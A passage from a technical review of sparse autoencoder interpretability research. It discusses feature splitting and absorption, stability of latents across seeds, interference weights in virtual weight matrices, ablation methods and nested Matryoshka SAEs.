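If a wide latent combines several simpler ones, its output vector should be roughly a sum of theirs. Leask and colleagues looked for such sums by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the output vectors of the first. Each input to the meta-SAE is one latent's output vector, rather than one token's activation vector as in an ordinary SAE. Given the nine output vectors for coloured shapes, a meta-SAE with six latents could recover the three colours and three shapes.

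Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 output vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary. Each output vector activated about four meta-latents. The output vector of a latent for Albert Einstein activated meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The vector for the Android operating system activated meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

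The researchers tested these decompositions by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so the test shows only that the meta-latents capture the latent's rough topic.

The pieces also resemble latents in narrower dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's output vectors with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar width and retrained the encoder, its reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is the best evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries combine latents from narrower ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the wide dictionary's output vectors, so its decompositions leave out much of what distinguishes that dictionary's latents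 from one another.

Even if an output vector decomposes in this way, the network may not have built the detector from the same parts. It might instead recognise Einstein as a unit and write a vector that overlaps with the one for scientists because similar words follow both. The meta-latent for words starting with E could reflect absorption. The result also depends on the width of the meta-SAE, since one with nine latents could return the nine coloured shapes unchanged.

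### A split as shares of energy

Suvorikova and colleagues measure how much of one latent corresponds to another, whereas a threshold only determines whether the two match. They use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the cheapest way to move goods from suppliers to customers. Here the goods are each latent's share of its dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared activation.

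A transport plan divides each latent's share of the energy in one dictionary among the latents of the other, so that each receiving latent gets exactly its own share. The transport cost per unit of energy from latent j to latent k is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is their co-activation scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This cost is zero if their activations are proportional and 2 if the latents never fire together. The method minimises the total cost plus a penalty for concentrating the energy on few latents.

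Suppose a narrow latent fires at strength 1 on 10% of tokens. Three wide latents with the same output vector split these tokens, firing on 5%, 3% and 2% of all tokens. The plan then sends 50%, 30% and 20% of the narrow latent's energy to them. Their values of ρ are the square roots of these shares, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45, so only one of the three children would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Absorption also appears in the plan. In the earlier example, the general feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with the specific one on 10%. The general latent has an energy of 0.3 when the latents are separate and 0.2 after absorption, when the specific latent supplies the rest. As the spreading penalty approaches zero, the plan assigns exactly one third of the general latent's original energy to the specific latent.

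Both calculations treat a small group of latents in isolation. In the first, all the energy must go to latents in the group, so the shares follow from arithmetic alone. In a full dictionary, many other latents can take up some of that energy. Suvorikova and colleagues have compared only SAEs of equal width, so they haven't yet shown that the method recovers real splits between a narrow and a wide dictionary.

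Some latents partially matched across SAEs trained from different random seeds. In TinyStories-1M, a latent in one SAE and a latent in another both respond mainly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent almost 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's energy. A one-to-one match would not show this asymmetry.

The researchers then used GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model, with five seeds at each of two widths. They ranked the latents in each SAE by energy. The strongest latents, with about half the energy, accounted for 16 to 29% of the transport cost between seeds, while the weakest, with about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40%. Weak latents therefore account for a disproportionate share of the differences between seeds. However, the strongest group contains only 2 to 16 latents, which often fire on punctuation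 and function words.

The shares depend heavily on the spreading penalty. When a dictionary is compared with itself, all of each latent's energy should go to its own copy. At the setting used for these figures, 73 to 81% did in GPT-2 and the larger TinyStories model, but only 28 to 29% did in Pythia. A Pythia latent whose energy spreads over several others has therefore not necessarily split. The choice of text also matters, since disagreement between the TinyStories-1M SAEs was about 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals, although the larger models showed no clear difference at a width of 3,072.

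### Different seeds

Estimates of how many latents recur across seeds vary widely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the latents in an SAE for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents recurred across seeds. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of the same width.

The type of SAE probably explains part of the gap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained an output vector whose cosine with the latent's own was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained such a vector, and unstable if at most 5%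 did. The next table compares several types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

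ReLU SAEs are the most stable, but they use almost three times as many active latents as a TopK SAE to reach about the same accuracy. Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs do, even at equal sparsity. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs. More training improves stability only up to a point, and in the main TopK setting the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

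Unstable latents affect the model less than stable ones. Removing a set of them harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. Unstable latents also fire less than half as often, and their automatic descriptions mention substrings more often (39% against 11%).

Latents with similar activations can still have different output weights. Bricken and colleagues compared the dictionaries for their two transformers and found that the median latent's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its best match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Logit weights agreed much less. For example, the two latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit weight correlation of only 0.23.

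In the most extreme case, both transformers had a latent for "pone", an abbreviation of the journal PLOS ONE in citations. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both latents strongly favour the full stop that comes next, and the thousands of other weights are mostly interference. When the researchers multiplied each activation by the logit weight of the token that actually followed, the results agreed well with the similarity of activations. A poor correlation across the whole vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that two latents do different things.

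Recurring latents might also reflect regularities in the text that any network would preserve. Bricken and colleagues fitted a dictionary to a transformer with shuffled weights. Apart from single-token latents, its latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of these SAEs' latents could still score well, so a high-scoring description doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the network learned.

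### Alternatives or a shared subspace

Two siblings may be alternatives that seldom occur together, or they may combine in varying proportions to cover a region of activation space. How often they fire together gives a first indication of which is the case. If each fires on 3% of tokens, and they fire independently, they will fire together on about 0.09%. A much higher rate suggests that they cover the region jointly. A much lower rate suggests that they are alternatives, though an encoder that silences one of them would produce the same pattern.

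Siblings can also be mutually exclusive and still share a subspace, as with the seven days in the earlier example, whose output vectors span only three dimensions. In GPT-2, Bussmann and Leask found some latents that fire on exactly one day and others that fire on several.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace spanned by unstable latents is more reproducible than the individual latents. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted well for another SAE's unstable latents. This supports the idea that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different axes within the same subspace. But the subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents, so we would expect considerable overlap anyway.

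An experiment on artificial data shows that the explanation can work. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Twenty directions in one plane can be combined in many equally good ways. If real siblings behave like this, the angle between two of their output vectors may depend more on the seed than on the network.

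### Is there a final list?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that wider dictionaries approach a set of "true features" and that narrow dictionaries summarise these features, but they had doubts about this. If some features are continuous, there may be no correct number of them to find.

Leask and colleagues require a final list to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its members divides into smaller ones. They conclude that no single width provides such a list, and recommend choosing the width that suits the task. Stitching shows that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, but the conjecture also predicts this. The meta-SAE results are a more serious objection, because under the conjecture the latents of wider dictionaries should be closer to the true features. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether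 a final list exists. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a version of the conjecture. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few atomic features. Under further conditions, they prove that a well-trained dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

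p_i ≥ C × (sum of p_j over all atoms beyond the m most common)

where p_i is the share of inputs that contain the atom and C is a constant. Wider dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee itself is modest. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows only as the square root of the width, although many more were recovered in simulations.

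Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two large embedding models, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the output vectors in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every wider one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their output vectors. For principal components, the directions along which data vary most, the overlap was usually close to zero and never above 15%. General latents also remained in the widest dictionaries, one of which contained about 115,000 parent-child pairs, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

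The theory predicts that parents lost through splitting should return in still wider dictionaries. Peng and colleagues saw one return, but this is not good evidence for an effect of width, because they also raised the number of active latents from 32 in the narrow dictionaries to 128 in the widest. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the tested words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048, three of these groups had their own latents, and the general latent fired on only 24 to 39% of the words in them. The widest dictionaries again had a good detector for "starts with a". When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in the narrow dictionaries too, the drop in detection disappeared, so the parent had been lost because too few latents could fire.

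This also helps reconcile the theory with Dorrell's proof that a strict parent and child can't both keep their latents. Dorrell studied a penalty on activations, whereas Peng and colleagues assume a fixed limit on the number of active latents. They assume the limit is high enough to cover every atom in an input, so there is less to gain from combining atoms. Whether an SAE keeps both parent and child may therefore depend more on how its designers enforce sparsity than on its width.

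Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE to break wide latents into narrow ones. Peng and colleagues also try the reverse, treating the latents of their widest dictionary as approximate atoms and writing narrower latents as sums of them. For example, a narrow latent that responds to the word "transform" in general decomposes into wide latents that include one for the Transformers films and toys and one for electrical transformers. Both attempts partly succeed, so writing one dictionary's output vectors as sums of another's can't settle which dictionary is more basic.

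A core of common latents recurs across changes of width, seed and training text, which would be hard to explain if dictionaries divided up activations arbitrarily. This part of the 2023 conjecture has held up well. Support for a final list of features is much weaker. Many latents depend on the seed or the sparsity setting, and a latent can recur without being atomic, because two features that always occur together would share a latent at any width. The evidence that parents and children coexist comes from embeddings of whole texts, and may not carry over to the token-by-token activations in which researchers have mostly studied splitting.

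Even if atomic features exist, their output vectors need not be unique. Suppose a parent feature has the direction (1, 0), its child has (0, 1), and both are present at strength 1. Latents with these output vectors reconstruct the input (1, 1) by each firing at 1. But a child latent with the output vector (−0.5, 1) works just as well if the parent latent fires at 1.5, since 1.5 × (1, 0) + (−0.5, 1) = (1, 1). Both versions use two active latents, so TopK training does not favour either, and the latents fire on the same inputs in both. In the second version, the output vectors have a cosine of −0.45, and the child latent appears to suppress the parent's output, although the features are perpendicular.

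## Testing whether an output weight has a real effect

A negative weight between two detectors means that the second would receive less input if the first fired. It doesn't show that the first ever fires when this reduction would make a difference. Similarly, a negative logit weight has little effect on a token that the rest of the model has already made very unlikely. To justify a claim of suppression, one has to calculate the weight, estimate its effect on real text, and check that estimate by removing the weight.

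### Weights that no single matrix contains

Detectors in different layers are connected through the residual stream, so the weight between them is usually virtual. To calculate all the virtual weights between two layers at once, put the output vectors of the earlier detectors in the columns of a matrix D and the input vectors of the later ones (encoder vectors, for latents) in the rows of a matrix E. The virtual weights are then

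V = E D

where the entry in row t and column s is the weight from earlier detector s to later detector t. Suppose two earlier latents have the output vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and two later latents have the encoder vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1). The rows of V are then (1, −0.2) and (0, 0.8). The −0.2 is the sum of 0.6 × 1 and 0.8 × (−1). If the second earlier latent fires at 5, it lowers the first later latent's input by 1. Logit weights are virtual weights too, with the tokens' unembedding vectors as the rows of E.

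These weights can't all vary independently. If 4,096 latents affect 4,096 tokens through a stream of 256 dimensions, there are 16.8 million virtual weights, but D and E together contain only 2.1 million numbers. Setting the important weights correctly therefore constrains the others. If a weight produced this way is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, researchers call it an interference weight.

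The earlier example of three features in two dimensions, with arrows 120° apart, shows how this can imitate suppression. The network's task is to copy each feature to its own output. Each arrow serves as both output vector and input vector, so the virtual weights are the dot products of the arrows:

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
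| To output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Each of the three features has a weight of −0.5 on the outputs of the other two, which suggests that it suppresses them. If only one feature is present, deleting the negative weights changes nothing, because the other two outputs are zero either way. If two features are present at strength 1, each of their outputs is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and deleting the negative weights restores the correct value of 1. So the negative weights never help. They exist because a matrix that passes through two dimensions has a rank of at most two, and copying three features exactly requires a rank of three.

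### Interference in a toy model

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a larger version of this network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature present on 2% of inputs. Only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights, those connecting a feature to its own output, do the intended job. The researchers measured how much the loss changed when they removed a weight, which let them distinguish real weights from interference. The resulting histogram has a large cluster around zero and a few high values, and it resembles the logit weights of a Hebrew latent that Bricken and colleagues had found in a real language model.

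Olah and colleagues then trained a second copy from a different random seed. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy didn't predict those in the other. This suggests checking a negative weight by retraining the model. If the weight reappears between the matching detectors, it is less likely to be an accident of how the features were packed. Olah and colleagues present all of this as preliminary. They stopped training early because the result looked more like a real model, but in a fully trained version the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still did not.

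Discarding small weights does not always remove interference, because real and interference weights can overlap in size. They overlapped in a harder toy model, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated circuit to imitate. That circuit had no negative weights, so none of the negative virtual weights in the imitation represented suppression in the original. Real and interference weights also overlap in size among the base64 latent's logit weights.

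Another variant had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. A likely reason is that pushing an output below zero does not increase the loss when its feature is absent anyway. If siblings are mutually exclusive, like latents for different days of the week, the most negative weights between them may therefore be the least meaningful.

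*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that networks can arrange correlated features so that they interfere constructively, each helping to reconstruct the others. An overlap between siblings that often fire together may therefore be useful, even though it comes from a shortage of dimensions.

### The journal-name latents

The two latents for the journal abbreviation "pone" come from different transformers, and both predict a full stop. Their logit weights are still negatively correlated because of interference.

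A single important token hardly affects a correlation over a whole vocabulary. Suppose there are 10,000 tokens, the full stop has a weight of 5 in both latents, and the other weights have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.05. The full stop adds 25/10,000, or 0.0025, to the covariance, and the other tokens subtract about 0.05, so the overall correlation is still about −0.05.

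Bricken and colleagues suggest that the latents' effects on the other tokens may not matter, because the direct path from the current token, the attention layer or other latents have already made those tokens implausible. They therefore count only a latent's weight on the token that actually came next. This works for the full stop but is a poor test of suppression, because a useful negative weight lowers the scores of tokens that do not come next, and the measure excludes those tokens.

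### A one-layer model with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and multiplied out every path through the residual stream. This gave about 331 million virtual weights in six families.

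| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Token scores | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position | Latents | 21.0 million |
| Latents | Token scores | 16.8 million |
| Tokens or positions, through an attention head | Token scores | 83.9 million |
| Tokens or positions, through an attention head | Latents | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | How much each head attends from one to the other | 104.9 million |

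The model has no layer normalisation, so the virtual weights are the same on every input. Once the transcoder's error is added back, the expanded version reproduces the original model's output exactly. It also lets researchers change one virtual weight on its own, whereas changing any entry of the original matrices would alter thousands of them.

For each weight, the researchers asked how much it changes the model's predictions (its effectiveness) and whether it improves them (its helpfulness). Effectiveness estimates how far the output probabilities move when the weight is removed. If a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the token scores, and p the output probabilities, then

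effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

where Var_p is the variance over tokens, with each token counted in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over the text. A weight w on the score of a single token j contributes only s × w to that score, where s is the activation of its source, so the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

A large weight therefore has little effect if token j is always very unlikely when the source is active. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For a weight on a token's score, it is

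helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × (1 if j comes next, otherwise 0)]

The next table applies both formulas to a latent that fires at 1 and has a weight of −1 on some token. The averages cover only the places where the latent fires.

| Token's probability with the weight in place | How often the token comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Never | 0.000005 | 0.000017 |
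| 20% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.095 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.08 | −0.105 |

The weight lowers the token's score by 1 in every row. This barely changes the token's probability in the first row, but cuts it from 40% to about 20% in the other two. That improves the prediction if the token comes next 20% of the time and worsens it if the token comes next 40% of the time, so suppression can be real and still harm the model's predictions. Effectiveness is the better guide to whether suppression is real, and helpfulness is the better guide to whether training would favour it.

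### From "IN" to "utions"

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict a final "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

The largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of the token "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect the weight has is bad. The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths push the score of "utions" back down. When the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top places and "E" rose to second, behind "T".

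This is strong evidence that interference weights exist in trained language models, because it doesn't depend on a dictionary. Both ends of the weight are ordinary tokens, so a badly chosen latent can't explain it.

In other detectors, the size of an output weight was an inconsistent guide to whether it helped. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and easy to interpret, and the most negative ones lowered Latin-script tokens such as " European". A latent for the ends of French words had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, where they were useless or harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved those tokens down the list but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

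### A latent that depends on inhibition

One latent fires on line breaks in blocks of code declarations and barely responds to other whitespace. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but these are misleading because the position signal that arrives directly almost cancels the one that arrives through attention. The direct weight from the line break is positive but small. The most effective and helpful weights include large negative ones from spaces and other whitespace.

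These negative weights make the latent selective. In code, attention raises its input about equally on line breaks and other whitespace. Suppose the latent activates when its input exceeds 2, attention contributes 3 in both cases, and the direct weights are 0.1 for a line break and −2.5 for a run of spaces. The inputs are then 3.1 and 0.5, so only the line break activates the latent. Without the negative weight, the run of spaces would give an input of 3 and activate it too.

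Many measures would miss this effect. A common shortcut multiplies the source's activation by the weight, but only where the target is active. The negative weight has done its job precisely where the target is silent, so the shortcut gives it a value of zero. Turner and colleagues instead recalculated the latent's activation without the weight:

change = f(u) − f(u − sw)

Here u is the latent's input and f is its activation function. In the example, the change is 0 − 3 = −3. Discarding weights between detectors that never fire together is risky for the same reason. It removes many interference weights, but also any weight that reliably prevents its target from firing.

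This case shows that negative virtual weights can be necessary to a language model's computation, although the inhibition comes from a token rather than a sibling latent. A one-layer model has no later latents for a sibling to inhibit. Negative weights account for about 31% of the total effectiveness across the model, but this figure includes weights that only lower attention.

### How many weights can be removed

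Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families on a billion tokens to find out how size, effectiveness and helpfulness are related in general. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Both kinds also occurred at moderate levels of effectiveness, but only helpful weights occurred at the highest levels. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

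The researchers then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and tested it on text they had not used to score the weights. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the (geometric) average probability the model gave to the correct token fell by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, so that probability fell by about 7%. The model performed badly with only 1% of the weights left, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model.

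Ranking by effectiveness worked far better than ranking by size in every family except the negative weights from latents to token scores. These are the weights researchers most often interpret as suppression, so effectiveness scores need extra care there.

Most virtual weights can therefore be ignored, but many useful ones remain. In a larger random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Only 2.4% of all weights supplied 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% supplied 99%. Even so, 2.4% of 331 million is about 8 million weights, more than twice the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of units would help more than a better way of scoring weights.

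Both measures also depend on the arbitrary zero point of logit weights, which determines the effect of setting a weight to zero. In the earlier base64 example, the digit latent had a weight of 3 on zf and 1 on 7. Setting the 1 to zero would lower the score of 7, so the latent would appear to promote 7. To check whether the latent suppresses digits relative to other base64 tokens, the test should replace the 1 with 3.

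### Reading latents from weights in larger models

Scoring every virtual weight took about half a billion tokens of text, even for this tiny model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used a less demanding method for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used each latent's weights to predict what it does, then tested a sample of the predictions by ablation.

Their framework consists of four comparisons. Multiplying a latent's encoder vector by the token embeddings shows which input tokens should activate it. Multiplying its output vector by the unembedding matrix gives its logit weights. The other two multiply the output vector by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads. The query product shows how the latent changes what its position attends to, and the key product shows how it changes the amount of attention that position receives.

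A latent's output weights count as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of latents per layer meet this standard in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama. In Llama the share rises from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last. A language model given only the top tokens mostly assigned the same labels, but the comparison left out latents that met only some of the criteria.

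For the ablation test, Liu and Deng chose 100 semantic latents in each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama. They ran the model on the text where each latent fires most strongly, set the latent to zero at that point, and measured the change in the score of the latent's top token. Where they could, they paired each latent with a control from the same layer that had no semantic pattern, had an output vector within 5% of the same length, and fired at the same position.

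Removing a semantic latent changed the score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. This shows that a coherent set of top tokens usually reflects a real effect of the latent.

The researchers matched each control to its semantic latent only by the length of the output vector, but a latent's contribution is its activation times that vector. Each semantic latent was at its peak activation, while its control only had to be active, so stronger activation may explain part of the difference. The researchers also measured the shift in the whole next-token distribution, and removing a semantic latent again had a much larger median effect than removing its control. But neither measure isolates the tokens whose logits a latent lowers, so the test gives no direct evidence about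 negative logit weights, which could still be mostly interference.

Liu and Deng also point out that this kind of ablation tests only what a latent writes. Setting a latent to zero can't show whether its encoder vector was interpreted correctly. This matters for siblings because, in a ReLU dictionary, the encoder keeps one sibling inactive on inputs where another fires.

### How splitting dilutes a score

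In Llama, 9.75% of latents passed a test for specialised effects on attention, compared with 53.8% in Gemma 2 9B. Liu and Deng suggest feature splitting as one reason, since the Llama dictionaries have 32,768 latents and the Gemma ones 16,384. Suppose a single latent would write the vector x, but a wider dictionary splits it into two siblings that write αx and (1 − α)x. If the single latent would score S on a measure proportional to the output vector, the siblings score αS and (1 − α)S. Both may miss a threshold that the single latent would have passed.

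Attention makes the loss from splitting larger. Suppose a latent has a score of 6 with one key and 0 with 1,000 others. The softmax gives the first key e⁶ / (e⁶ + 1,000), or about 29% of the attention. If splitting halves the score to 3, the share falls to about 2%.

This argument assumes that the siblings fire together and add up to x. If they fire on different inputs, like the base64 latents for letters and digits, each has to write the whole vector, so none is diluted. The argument also ignores the framework's normalisation of each output vector before scoring, which makes αx and x identical. Dilution would return if the siblings pointed in different directions. For example, if each sibling writes half of x plus or minus an equally long perpendicular part, its normalised score is 71% of the original, not 50%. Liu and Deng offer splitting as a hypothesis and don't test it, but it is still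 a good reason to score a group of siblings together before concluding that a concept has no effect.

### Choosing what to remove

An ablation needs a replacement value. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists several that researchers have used, including zero, the component's average and its usual value with added noise, and proposes the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Zero and the average are almost the same for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, but they can differ a lot for a dense latent or a neuron. In those cases, a suppression effect that appears with only one of them is doubtful.

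Removing one detector at a time can also miss an effect. As Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the parts of a network need not combine linearly, so a complete account would require testing every combination, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n parts. Suppose a later latent receives an input of 1, from which two sibling detectors each subtract 2. Removing either sibling leaves an input of −1, so the later latent stays inactive and neither sibling seems to matter. Removing both leaves an input of 1, which activates it.

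For two siblings, all four combinations are easy to run. Let s_AB be a token's score with both siblings in place, s_A and s_B the scores with only A or only B, and s_0 the score with neither. Then

interaction = (s_AB − s_A) − (s_B − s_0)

The interaction between sibling features A and B is B's effect on a token's score when A is present minus B's effect when A is removed. If A lowers the score by 2, B raises it by 3, and their effects add, the interaction is 3 − 3 = 0. The siblings oppose each other on that token, but neither changes the other's effect. If A turns off a later detector through which B acts, B's effect might fall from 3 to 1, for an interaction of −2. The calculation should use scores rather than probabilities, because the softmax makes effects on probabilities interact even when effects on scores add.

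### A procedure for two siblings

To show that two sibling features have opposed effects on a token, we need evidence that these effects occur on the same inputs. To show that one sibling lowers the other's activation, we also need to identify a path from the first to the second, such as a virtual weight into a later layer or a TopK SAE's limit on how many features can be active at once.

1. Compare the output vectors, and compare their cosine similarity with that of random pairs from the same dictionary. This catches the error of treating ordinary crowding as opposition. It can't rule out suppression, because a detector can inhibit a later one whatever the angle between their output vectors.

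2. Compare the logit weights on tokens that are plausible where the siblings fire, using differences between tokens instead of signs. This catches opposite vectors that have similar effects on the output, and also disagreements that consist only of interference, as with the journal-name latents. For the base64 siblings, the comparison to make is between digits and other base64 tokens.

3. Measure co-activation. This catches cancellation that never takes place, since the causal similarity of two latents is zero if they never fire together. A low count is not evidence against suppression of activity, however, because successful suppression also produces one. If both siblings are in the same SAE, an artificial activation that contains both features can show whether the encoder keeps one of them silent.

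4. Ablate one sibling and measure the other's activation and its effect on token scores, then repeat with the roles reversed and with both removed. A control should make an equally large contribution at the same position, which means matching activation times output vector. This step catches weights that look important but change nothing, and the run with both removed catches siblings that can stand in for each other. For the digit latent, the most direct test is to raise only its low weights on digits. If digits remain just as unlikely after a lone digit, another path has already ruled them out, and the low weights are not what suppresses them.

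5. Repeat the measurement on text that played no part in choosing the siblings, the tokens or the thresholds, and include weak activations as well as the strongest. This catches patterns that arise from searching through millions of pairs for the most striking one. It's also worth trying a different kind of text, since Dorrell found latents that never fired together on ordinary web pages but did so constantly on Python code.

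## Training methods that reduce, organise or use splitting

Several newer SAE designs change the training objective to discourage splitting or absorption. These designs also help researchers test what causes the two effects. If absorption falls when researchers change one training pressure and keep the network and the text the same, that pressure probably contributed to it. But a method can produce the hierarchy its designers wanted even when the network has none.

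### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, placed small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. In their main design, the first 2,048 latents form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 form the next, and the largest contains all 65,536. The five dictionaries share one encoder and one set of output vectors. Each training step works as follows:

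1. The encoder computes the activations of all latents, and the SAE keeps the strongest.
2. The SAE reconstructs the input from the first 2,048 latents alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on.
3. Training lowers the sum of the five squared errors, Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖², where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

Early latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while late latents contribute only to the last, so general features, which help on many inputs, tend to become early latents.

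In the earlier example of absorption, the parent feature, with direction w1, occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with its child, with direction w2, on another 10%. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by about 0.06λ. Suppose that the parent latent also forms an inner dictionary by itself. If it fires whenever the parent feature is present, the inner reconstruction misses only the child's direction, and the average squared error is 0.1. Absorption stops it from firing when the child is present, so the inner reconstruction misses both directions and the error rises to 0.2. With λ at 0.1, absorption would lower the full dictionary's penalty by 0.006 but raise the inner dictionary's error by 0.1.

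Bussmann and colleagues trained nested SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. With 40 active latents per token on average, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE, and needed one latent for the average letter instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

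The researchers also compared how several SAEs represented one concept in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the general latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and its general latent still fired on both names.

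The dictionaries in the Gemma comparison had the same width and average sparsity, so absorption isn't inevitable in a wide, sparse dictionary. With three levels instead of five, the reconstruction harmed the language model's predictions less, but absorption was worse.

This is weaker evidence about the network itself. An inner dictionary has so few latents that it would tend to learn broad ones whatever the network contained. For example, a nested SAE's first level might well contain a general latent for the token " P", although the network seemed to have no such detector. For first letters, the earlier probes and ablations are independent evidence of a general feature. Bussmann and colleagues also tested nested SAEs on a model trained on chess games, where researchers can list the relevant features of the board in advance. Nested SAEs did about as well as other designs when few latents were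 active, and slightly worse when many were.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

The inner levels of a nested SAE are themselves narrow SAEs. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when a narrow SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature often mixes in part of the other, an effect called hedging.

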